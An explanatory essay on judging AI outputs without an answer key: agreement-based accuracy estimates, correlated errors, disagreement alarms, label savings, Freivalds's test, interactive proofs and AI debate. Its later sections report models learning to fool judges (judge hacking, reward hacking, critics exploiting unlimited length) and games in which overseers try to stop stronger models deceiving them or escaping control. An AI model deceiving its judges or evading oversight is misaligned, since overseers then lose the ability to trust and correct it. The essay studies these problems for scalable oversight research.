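One agreement rate isn't enough to find two accuracies. If two judges agree 68% of the time, both may be 80% accurate, or one may be 90% accurate and the other 72.5%, or one may be perfect and the other 68% accurate. A third judge gives us two more agreement rates, and so three equations for three unknowns. Suppose judges A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 58%, and B and C 56%. Subtracting 1 from twice each rate gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. To find A's advantage, we multiply the two figures that involve A and divide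 by the one that doesn't:

(2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

The square root is 0.8, so A is 90% accurate. The other equations then give 80% for B and 60% for C.

But 0.64 has another square root, −0.8. If A is right only 10% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, the agreement rates are the same. Similarly, if three equally accurate judges agree pairwise 68% of the time, each is either 80% accurate or 20% accurate. More verdicts won't show which is true, because reversing every answer in the unknown key leaves the agreement rates unchanged.

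We need outside information to tell whether each judge is 80% or 20% accurate, though a little may be enough. Suppose we know the correct answer in one case, and the majority of the three judges gets it right. The probability of this is about 90% if each judge is 80% accurate and about 10% if each is 20% accurate. If we started with even odds, they are now almost 9 to 1 in favour of 80% accuracy. After three such successes, they are more than 600 to 1. In practice, most people assume that their judges are better than chance. This is often sensible, but persuasive wrong answers could make the assumption false.

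Real judges also tend to make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that allows for this. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, credits them with the first treatment of how to grade doctors when nobody knows the right answers to their cases. The method works roughly like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each case as a provisional answer.
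2. Estimate how often each doctor departs from these answers, separately for cases where the answer is "yes" and cases where it is "no".
3. Use these error rates to weight the doctors' votes, and work out how probable each answer now is.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

The weights can overturn a majority. Suppose a doctor who is right 90% of the time says "yes", and two doctors who are right 60% of the time say "no". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the first doctor's answer gives odds of 9 to 1 for "yes", and each of the other answers gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for "no". The combined odds are 4 to 1 for "yes".

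### When judges share errors

All these estimates assume that the judges err independently once we fix the correct answer. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell wrote down equations in 2014 that do without this assumption. For two judges and yes-or-no verdicts, let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates and e₁₂ the probability that both err on the same case. Then

a = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

The equation is always true, but e₁₂ is a new unknown. Three judges have three error rates and three shared error rates, but we observe only three pairwise agreement rates. We must therefore assume something about the shared errors to estimate each judge's error rate.

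The next table shows what happens if we wrongly assume that judges' errors are independent. Every judge is 80% accurate, and only the share of cases where both judges in a pair err varies.

| Cases on which both judges err | How often they agree | Accuracy we would infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 72% |
| 4% (independent errors) | 68% | 80% |
| 8% | 76% | 86% |
| 12% | 84% | 91% |
| 20% (identical errors) | 100% | 100% |

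If three judges make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree and look perfect, while judges whose mistakes rarely coincide look worse than they are. Someone who chose judges by their agreement would therefore tend to choose those that share errors.

Two judges can share errors even if neither copied the other and they learned from different material. Suppose half the cases are easy and every judge gets them right, while on the hard half each judge is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Each judge is then 80% accurate overall, but two judges err together on 8% of all cases, as in the third row. This difference in difficulty is enough to make the inferred accuracy six points too high. Sorting the cases by difficulty and treating each group separately would remove the problem, but we'd need some way to recognize the difficult ones.

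A process reliabilist can say that estimating accuracy from agreement rates is reliable when judges err independently and unreliable when they share errors. But both kinds of judges can produce the same agreement rates, so we cannot tell from the rates alone which kind we have, as with Roxanne's two instruments.

### Alarms that need no answer key

Corrada-Emmanuel is more cautious and tries to rule out some accuracies instead of estimating the true ones. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), he describes the regress of verifiers as a problem of "infinite monitoring chains" and proposes using disagreements between judges as an alarm.

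The simplest version relies only on the fact that judges who disagree can't both be right. Suppose two judges disagree on six of ten yes-or-no questions. Together they have made at least six mistakes, so at least one of them has made three or more and is at most 70% accurate. If we required both to be at least 80% accurate, at least one has failed. We don't know which, but we needed no answer key and no assumption that their errors are independent.

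Corrada-Emmanuel applies a more elaborate version to 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges compare two chatbots' answers. For each pair, a grader says that answer A is better, that answer B is better or that they tie. The two graders were GPT-4 and a panel of the people who made the benchmark. The alarm uses only the number of times each grader gave each verdict. It checks all 351 ways a correct key could divide 25 comparisons among the three verdicts, to see whether any would allow both graders to meet a minimum accuracy for every verdict. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that none would allow both to be right more than half the time for every verdict. In the longer paper, he reports that the alarm sounds when the minimum is set above 46%.

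The published counts do not support either figure, as the following key shows.

| | A is better | B is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts from the panel | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Verdicts from GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| A possible correct key | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Most the panel could have right | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Most GPT-4 could have right | 4 | 15 | 3 |

With this key, the panel could be right on five of the six comparisons in which A is better, ten of the fifteen in which B is better, and all four ties. GPT-4 could be right on four, fifteen and three of these, respectively. Both graders would be right on at least two-thirds of the comparisons in each of the three categories, so an alarm set at 50% should not go off. This key also fits how often each pair of verdicts occurred together.

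The simple argument still gives a valid result here. By the counts in the shorter paper, the graders disagreed on 9 of the 25 comparisons, so at least one of them made five or more mistakes and was at most 80% accurate. This is much weaker than the papers' conclusion, but it follows from the verdicts alone.

Corrada-Emmanuel also compares both graders with the majority votes of human experts. The panel matched those votes on only one of the four comparisons in which the experts judged A better, and GPT-4 matched them on only one of the seven ties. Measured this way, each grader was less than 50% accurate on at least one type of verdict, but finding this out required the experts' votes. Those votes are also uncertain, because the human experts in MT-Bench agreed with one another only about 80% of the time. By the same argument as before, two experts who disagree on a fifth of the cases can't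 both be more than 90% accurate.

Even a correctly calculated alarm does not go off when judges agree on an error. If two judges answer "yes" to every question, both are perfect under an answer key on which "yes" is always correct, and logic alone cannot rule out that key. A judge that tends to make the same errors as another therefore adds almost nothing to the alarm. Corrada-Emmanuel compares these alarms to smoke alarms, which warn that something is wrong without showing what it is.

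He also suggests treating a proposed answer key as one more test-taker. If two judges are consistent with each other but not with the key, either the judges or the key may be wrong. This happened with the FrontierMath problem, where the models' answers conflicted with the expected one and the problem turned out to be misstated. If the judges and the key all make the same mistake, the alarm still won't detect it.

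Disagreement among judges can at least help people choose which outputs to review. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) proposes a system that sends an output to a person when its model judges differ too much. The small models tested as judges agreed with the labels on 49 annotated cases only 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, and Dussert leaves testing the disagreement signal to later work. Such a system should save people from reviewing many easy cases, but they would miss the errors on which the judges agreed unless it also sent them a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

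### How many human labels a judge can save

A sample of human labels solves some of these problems. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most existing systems either treat a judge's verdicts as ground truth or correct them by rules of thumb. It proposes building the judge's error rates into the calculation instead. For example, take again the judge that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of incorrect ones, and suppose it accepts 26% of a new batch. If s is the share of the batch that is correct, then

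0.26 = 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s)

and s is 20%. Someone who simply counted acceptances would have said 26%. The correction depends on the error rates, though. If we know only that the judge accepts between 5% and 15% of incorrect outputs, s could be anywhere from about 15% to 25%.

We usually learn those rates by having people label some of the outputs. A judge may reduce the number of labels needed, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a limit on this in a 2025 paper subtitled "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data". If the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of correcting its verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

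To see where the limit comes from, suppose we want to know how often a model is right. We run the judge on a very large number of its outputs, have people label a random sample, and use the sample to correct the judge's overall acceptance rate. The judge helps only insofar as its verdicts predict the human labels. If ρ is the correlation between them, and we would have needed n labels without the judge, then for the same precision we now need about

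n(1 − ρ²)

So the judge saves more than half the labels only if ρ² is above one half. For the next table, we assume that the model is right 80% of the time, that the judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect outputs, and that we would have needed 1,000 labels without the judge.

| Judge's accuracy | Labels still needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 891 |
| 80% | 735 |
| 90% | 468 |
| 95% | 268 |

A judge as accurate as the model saves only about a quarter of the work in this example, but it could save more if it made different mistakes. The most helpful judge with 80% accuracy would reject every incorrect output and make all its mistakes on correct ones. It would reject 40% of all outputs, half of them wrongly, and we would still need 625 labels. If the model and the judge were each right 99% of the time, and the judge still made mistakes only on correct outputs, we would need 505. The number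 approaches 500 as the model and the judge improve together, but never falls below it.

A good model's errors are rare. If only 1% of its outputs are wrong, a judge that misclassifies 1% of all outputs flags as many correct outputs as wrong ones, and it may also miss some of the wrong ones.

The limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no better model to judge them. An older, weaker judge can still be useful for a quick check, and halving the cost of expert labels may be worth a lot. The theorem concerns only how precisely we can measure a model's accuracy, so a weaker judge may still be right about a particular output. The theorem also assumes that the human labels are correct, which the three benchmark audits give us reason to doubt.

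### Correlated errors among models

How much models actually share errors is a matter for experiment. Simply counting agreements won't tell us, because two good models agree often just by both being right. Two models that are each 95% accurate and err independently agree on 90.5% of yes-or-no questions. We can adjust for this by subtracting the agreement we expect by chance and dividing by the most that could remain:

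(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two judges that are each 80% accurate would be expected to agree 68% of the time if their errors were independent. If they actually agree 84% of the time, their score is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A score of 0 would mean independent errors, and a score of 1 would mean complete agreement.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues introduce a more refined measure of this kind, called CAPA, and use it to compare language models. They report that model judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, which extends earlier findings that judges favour their own outputs. They also report that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Kim and colleagues also found in 2025 that more accurate models tend to share errors, even when the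 models come from different companies.

A plausible explanation for the first result is that a judge is less likely to detect a mistake in another model's answer if it would have made the same mistake itself. This would raise the scores of models similar to the judge without any deliberate favouritism.

The second is more troubling for anyone who estimates accuracy from agreement. Suppose several models each get 5% of questions wrong, and each model shares four-fifths of its errors with any other. Any two agree 98% of the time, so the formula for independent judges gives an error rate of 1% instead of 5%. As models improve, people also find it harder to spot the remaining mistakes, so they may rely more on other models just as those models become less independent.

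Shared errors can also enter through the answer key. In the experiments in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 code samples, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. The paper calls these model-made labels a real weakness. Every judge and agent came from the same family of models. If a judge and a key have independent errors, comparing them usually makes a good judge look worse than it is. If the same kind of model produced both, their shared errors count as successes and may make the judge look better.

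### How accurate model judges are

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure judges' accuracy on questions with objectively correct answers. They had GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, answer difficult questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming several times each. They kept questions on which it gave both right and wrong answers, and made 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Because the same model wrote both answers in a pair, a judge could not rely much on differences in style.

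The labels came from existing answer keys and automatic checkers. To remove pairs that a checker had marked wrongly because of formatting, Tan and colleagues had a second model grade the answers and discarded pairs where it disagreed with the checker. This filter is sensible, but it would leave in any error the model and the checker shared.

Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If its two choices differed, the result counted as wrong. A judge that chose at random each time would pick the correct answer twice in 25% of cases, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. A judge that picked an answer arbitrarily but chose the same one in both orders would score about 50%, which is the figure the paper uses for random guessing. A score of 40% may therefore reflect inconsistency more than a preference for wrong answers.

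GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with a prompt that told it to work out its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%. Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 80.9% at its highest setting. These models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current judges, but some of the comparisons between them are still useful.

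Judging was not generally easier than solving. GPT-4o answered 54.6% of the questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.6%, close to their scores as judges. The results varied widely by subject. GPT-4o scored 75% when judging mathematics but only 59% when solving it, while Claude solved 88% of the programming problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly. A judge's accuracy in one subject may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy in another.

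Models also had particular trouble spotting their own mistakes. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude's answers, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Part of the fall came from the second set being harder, since other models also did worse on it. Even GPT-4o, whose own answers made up the first set, dropped from 56.6% to 53.9%, though this was a much smaller fall than Claude's.

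Judges in 2026 can be very accurate on easy tasks. The models that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested averaged 96.5% accuracy, but they mostly had to decide whether an answer matched the correct one they were given. Judging an argument is harder, even when the judge is given the right conclusion.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a jury of three OpenAI models a harder task. Other models had analysed code for security flaws. The jury saw the code, the analysis, the final answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. On 59 analyses by one model, the jury's verdict matched the human label 42% of the time. Labelling every analysis correct would have matched the human label 53% of the time.

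The jury was too lenient about serious errors. Human reviewers had judged 34 of the three models' analyses incorrect, but the jury gave that label to only 4 of them. When stricter instructions required it to quote evidence from the code, the jury called almost nothing correct. The results were somewhat better when Li and colleagues counted only whether the jury distinguished correct analyses from all others, but the improvement over the baseline was too small to rule out chance.

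The task was difficult for people too. A second expert, given the same material as the jury, agreed only moderately with the first human labels, with a chance-adjusted score of 0.56. The jury scored about 0.15 against either person. Some of its apparent mistakes may therefore reflect uncertain labels, but the two people agreed with each other much more than the jury agreed with either of them.

In one case, according to an analysis, a program would reserve too little memory for text containing a hidden end marker, because the function that measured the text would stop at the marker and the program would then copy more than it had made room for. But the functions that copied the text stopped at the same marker, so the danger did not exist. Both human reviewers rejected the analysis. The jury had all the relevant code but accepted the analysis unanimously, so a check for disagreement among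 its members would not have flagged the mistake. The experiment did not include a jury of models from several companies. Such a jury might have caught the mistake, though evidence that capable models share errors suggests that changing the supplier would not always be enough.

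## How a weaker judge can reach correct verdicts on a stronger system

On JudgeBench, GPT-4o was about as good at judging answers as at producing them. For other tasks, such as factoring, checking an answer is far easier than finding one. The best checks hardly ever accept a wrong answer, even from someone trying to cheat.

### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, takes n³ multiplications by the ordinary method, or a billion if n is 1,000. Suppose a computer we don't trust claims that the product is C. In the 1970s the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick test:

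1. Write down a list r of n numbers, tossing a coin for each to decide whether it is 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if steps 2 and 3 give the same list, and reject it otherwise.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only n² multiplications, so one round of the test takes three million instead of a billion.

Suppose A has rows (2, 3) and (1, 4), and B has rows (1, 2) and (5, 1). Their product has rows (17, 7) and (21, 6), but the computer returns C, whose last entry is 8 instead of 6. If r is (0, 1), then B times r is (2, 1), and A times that is (7, 6). C times r is (7, 8), so we reject C. If r is (1, 0), both calculations give (17, 21) and we miss the error. Two of the four possible lists of 0s and 1s, (0, 1) and (1, 1), expose the error.

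A wrong C passes with at most half of the possible lists. It must differ from the true product in at least one column. We can pair the lists so that the two in each pair differ only at that column's position. Switching from one list to the other adds or removes that column of C on one side of the comparison, and the matching column of the true product on the other. Since these columns differ, the two sides can't be equal for both lists, so C fails with at least one list in every pair.

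So each round misses an error with probability at most one half, and twenty independent rounds all miss it with probability at most (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million. A correct product always passes. For n = 1,000, the twenty rounds take 60 million multiplications, 6% of the work of multiplying the matrices.

Unlike a model judge's error rate, the error bound on Freivalds's test holds for every wrong matrix, even one chosen to fool the test, as long as whoever chose it didn't know the random vector r beforehand. Someone who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put all the errors in the second column, where the test would miss them.

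### Questioning an unlimited prover

In the 1980s computer scientists generalized this idea to *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover who has unlimited power but may be dishonest. Suppose Vera can't tell red from green, and Paul claims that two balls that look the same to her are different colours. She shows him one in each hand, puts them behind her back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then she shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. Paul can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, and his chance of being right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. So if he answers correctly twenty times, Vera can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

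An interactive proof has two guarantees. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true, an honest prover will convince the verifier with high probability. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false, any prover, however powerful, has only a small probability of convincing the verifier. Vera therefore doesn't need to trust Paul or know how good his eyesight is.

Soundness holds only if the verifier follows the procedure. If Paul can see the swap in a mirror, his answers are no evidence about the colours. The claim must also be precise enough for such a procedure to exist. Within these limits, the method is powerful. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a verifier can check the answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of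 memory, however long that takes.

### Debate between models

Many questions people want to ask AI systems are too imprecise for an interactive proof. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a second model to question the first. The two models give competing answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then reads the exchange and decides which model was more truthful and useful. The game is zero-sum, so each model can gain by exposing the other's mistakes.

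A judge who has time to check only one step of a long calculation might still reach the right verdict if two parties argue about it. Alice says that a program with about a million steps prints 7, and Bob says it doesn't. Alice must state what the computer's memory contained halfway through. If Bob disagrees, they argue about the first half, and if he agrees, they argue about the second. They keep halving the disputed part until, after twenty rounds, a single step is left for the judge to check. If Alice was wrong and Bob has run the program, he can always choose a half that contains a mistake.

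*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case involving a large software change. One model writes the change, and a second model reviews it and claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the calculation to a library call and cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company's servers run a different version of the library from the one documented. The judge now only has to check a version number and doesn't need to understand the rest of the change.

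Irving and colleagues showed that with optimal debaters, a judge working in polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE. The result assumes that the honest debater can find and explain the flaw in any false argument. For debate to work with a human judge and arguments in ordinary language, lying convincingly must also be harder than refuting a lie. Nobody had tested this in 2018. The paper's only experiment used images of handwritten digits, and debate in natural language was still a proposal.

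The original theory also allowed the honest debater enormous computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. But the debaters then have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check, so they lose the advantage of narrowing it down to one step.

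### Obfuscated arguments

Alice can exploit the narrowing process if she finds a false argument whose flaw nobody can locate. Suppose she claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two very large primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of the ten claims must be false, but Bob doesn't know which. If he picks a range at random, he has a 10% chance of picking the one with the factor. Alice then splits that range into ten, and after three rounds the chance that he has picked correctly every time is one in a thousand.

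This is the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it had arisen in experiments. Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is either, as long as she makes sure Bob can't find it.

In *prover-estimator debate*, the 2025 proposal, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He gives a probability for each of Alice's claims, and she must pick one where he is wrong and say whether his probability is too high or too low. In the example, he can say that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor, and that exactly one of them contains one. Suppose Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low. In a simplified version of the scoring, she gains 0.1 if the range has no factor and loses 0.9 if it has one. If she can't locate the factor, her average gain is

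0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

She also gains nothing by saying that 90% is too high. An argument that neither side can examine therefore no longer helps her, and she loses points because Bob's initial estimate contradicts her claim that the number is prime.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this against any dishonest strategy Alice uses, while using only moderately more computation than she does. An honest Alice can also win, but only if she can answer every smaller claim into which she divides the problem and her argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its claims has a stability of 10, so a 1% risk of error in each claim may mean a 10% risk for the conclusion. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find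 that it works, the claim that most of them do has a stability of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

To protect the judge against false claims, the protocol rejects some true ones too. Alice can find no stable argument for these, so the protocol can't distinguish them from obfuscated false claims. The protocol is also restricted in practice because the bound on the computation Bob needs includes the factor 2³𐞥, where q is the number of claims into which Alice splits each problem. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

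An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected the mistake, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### Experiments with debate

The theorems can't establish whether real judges do better with debate. Early experiments with people in 2022 found no clear benefit. In 2024 Akbir Khan and others found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. The same year, Zachary Kenton and others got mixed results on tasks where the judge had all the information. When only the debaters could read the passage, they may have helped mainly by quoting evidence from it.

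These experiments often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, usually one the experimenters chose. Consultancy can be a poor way to inform a judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier finding that judges agreed with stronger consultants more often and were less accurate as a result.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a fairer version of consultancy, in which the model chose its own answer and then defended it. In their debates, a second copy of the model also said whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles with answers that a program could check. The gains below are in points out of 100, on a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers.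 The last two columns show how often the judge had checked the answer itself, in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
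| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three pairs and made no clear difference to the other two. Where it helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more correct ones. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, because that prompt improved the judge's performance without debate.

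The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which pairs benefited. It was nearly the same for the first and fourth pairs, at 8.5 and 8.7 points, but only one of them benefited. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling whether an answer was correct, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what it had read. Because there were only five pairs, and both conditions were missing in the same two, we can't tell how much each one matters.

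In the successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so the experimenters could have asked the critic for a verdict and ignored the judge. A judge is more useful when the critic might be dishonest, but these critics were free to take whichever side they believed. They also came from the same model that wrote the answers, and their mistakes were mostly failures to object, as we would expect if critic and answerer shared errors. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and letting the models reply to each other added nothing measurable.

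In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared people with models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both sides. Each of the 507 human participants took part in one debate or consultancy, and about half of them began with a false belief about the general topic.

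Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. After a consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. The rise with debate is encouraging, but about half of it could have come from participants simply abandoning their first opinions, since answering at random the second time would have made them right about half the time. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, 57.6% is also not clearly better than a coin toss. Combining several people's answers, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy. Letting groups discuss the debate afterwards made no further difference.

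Results varied widely among the models. When the experimenters gave the judges no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude's fall could be due to chance. Some models may have done worse because they already knew most of the answers and a debate gives the false claim as much space as the true one, though this doesn't explain why GPT-5.2, which also knew most of the answers, improved.

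In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), models that imitated people of various backgrounds judged claims about COVID-19 with 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for people. Having judges argue among themselves did not help in *SLMJury* (2026). The best such discussion reached 87.04%, slightly below the 87.81% that its strongest member achieved alone.

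In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model on mathematics problems. The model learned both to write solutions and to criticize them, and a weaker model judged. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when a program scored its answers against the correct ones. More importantly, the judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate without a critic but stayed accurate for much longer with one.

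This worked only after the experimenters limited the length of the criticisms. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, even when the solution was correct and the theory assumes that an honest solver would win. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this problem but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

### What happens as the gap grows

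Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the system becomes stronger than its overseer. They had language models play four games, in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping its control. They described the players' strength with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the opponent's rating in a game is D points above the overseer's, then the overseer wins with probability

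1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

An opponent rated 400 points higher wins about 91% of the time. Engels and colleagues also rated each model's general ability and estimated how skill in each game rises with that rating.

They then asked whether a chain of overseers would do better than one. In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which, if the oversight succeeds, becomes the trusted overseer of the next. This resembles the regress of verifiers in reverse. Suppose we want to oversee a system 800 points above our trusted model in general ability, overseers have a 400-point advantage in the game over equally able opponents, and skill in the game rises point for point with general ability. If every step must succeed, we get the following results.

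| Steps | Difference in general ability at each step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are individually safer, but needing more of them creates more chances to fail. Four steps work best here, and even then the process fails two-thirds of the time. The calculation treats the steps as independent. If a model that deceived its overseer helped the next model do the same, the real chance of success would be lower.

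Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success in their own games with the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points. The chance was 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden killer), 10.0% for finding malicious changes in code, and 9.4% for a simulated attempt to escape. In debate it was 51.7%, only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. As the gap grew further, the chance of success fell towards 50% in debate and towards zero in the other games.

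These are extrapolations from simple games played by models that are now old, using a public popularity ranking to measure general ability. Still, the main finding is plausible, and it means that a judge's success against one system is a poor guide to its success against a much stronger one.

A judge's size relative to the model it judges may not be the only thing that matters. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school arithmetic and measured how quickly they learned to make a judge accept wrong answers. One model faced a judge about six times its size, and another faced a better judge about five times its size. The first model fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner, although it should have taken at least as long if relative size were what protected a judge. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start also accepted fewer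 wrong answers later. But Wang tested only twelve combinations, too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of relative size, and only one judge was smaller than the model it judged.

### The arrangement as the reliable process

Vera can't tell red from green, yet her belief that the balls differ is extremely well supported. A process reliabilist can explain this by counting the coin, her hidden hands and Paul's answers as parts of the process that produced her belief. The whole process is reliable, although no part of it would be if she used it alone, since her eyes can't see the difference and Paul might be lying.

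In a debate, the judge typically reasons that Bob found no real flaw in Alice's answer, so it is probably correct. Whether this inference is conditionally reliable depends on Bob. His failure to find a flaw is good evidence that there isn't one if he would have found and clearly explained any that existed, but very weak evidence if he is incompetent or cooperating with Alice, even though the judge reads the same words and reasons in the same way in both cases. Anyone stating a truth ratio for debate must therefore specify the debaters, the rules and the kind of question as well as the judge. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, removing the word limit created a different process with a lower truth ratio, although the judge was the same.

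On the externalist view, a judge can gain a justified belief this way without knowing why the rules favour the truth. BonJour would probably object that such a judge is no better off than Norman the clairvoyant. Vera has a stronger reply to this objection, because she can easily see why a dishonest Paul would fail. Few people who judge debates between models could explain this as well, and the experiments suggest that they should be cautious about trying.

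### Establishing that the arrangement works

This arrangement leaves open how anyone knows that it is reliable, so the regress may only have moved from the judge to the arrangement. For Freivalds's test, anyone who can follow the argument about pairs of lists can see that the test works for every matrix, and they then have to trust only some arithmetic and some coin tosses.

Debate has theorems too, but they rest on the assumptions that the judge is right about the small questions at the end, that the debaters play well, and that the honest debater has an argument the judge can follow. We can find out whether these assumptions are true only by testing them.

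Experimenters usually test debate on questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. If a judge who would be right half the time alone is right 90% of the time with debate, then debate has helped her answer questions she could not have answered reliably from her own knowledge. If 300 debates all end in correct verdicts, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, as long as later questions come from the same source as the test questions.

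Questions that nobody can answer don't come from the same source as the questions we can use for testing. In the older form of debate, Bob has to pick the false claim. If we test this method with four-digit numbers and Alice says that 2,491 is prime, Bob finds the factor 47 and wins. He would win every such debate, so we might conclude that the method is perfect. But with 600-digit numbers he would nearly always lose. We couldn't predict this from the four-digit tests, because they include no case where Bob knows that Alice is wrong but can't show where.

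We can do better by constructing hard questions with known answers. A tester can multiply two huge primes and keep them secret, so that she knows the factors but the debaters have no practical way to find them. She can also hide a fault in a program and see whether the critic finds it and convinces the judge. These tests are closer to the questions we care about, though the faults people plant may be easier to find than those that models introduce by accident or on purpose.

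Some conditions for success can also be checked without an answer key. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge tests what the critic says. Anyone can see whether the judge tests the critic's claims by reading the judge's reasoning, even on an unsolved problem. Checking whether the critic is better requires known answers to problems of the same kind. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to tasks such as designing experiments, where no program can check the answer.

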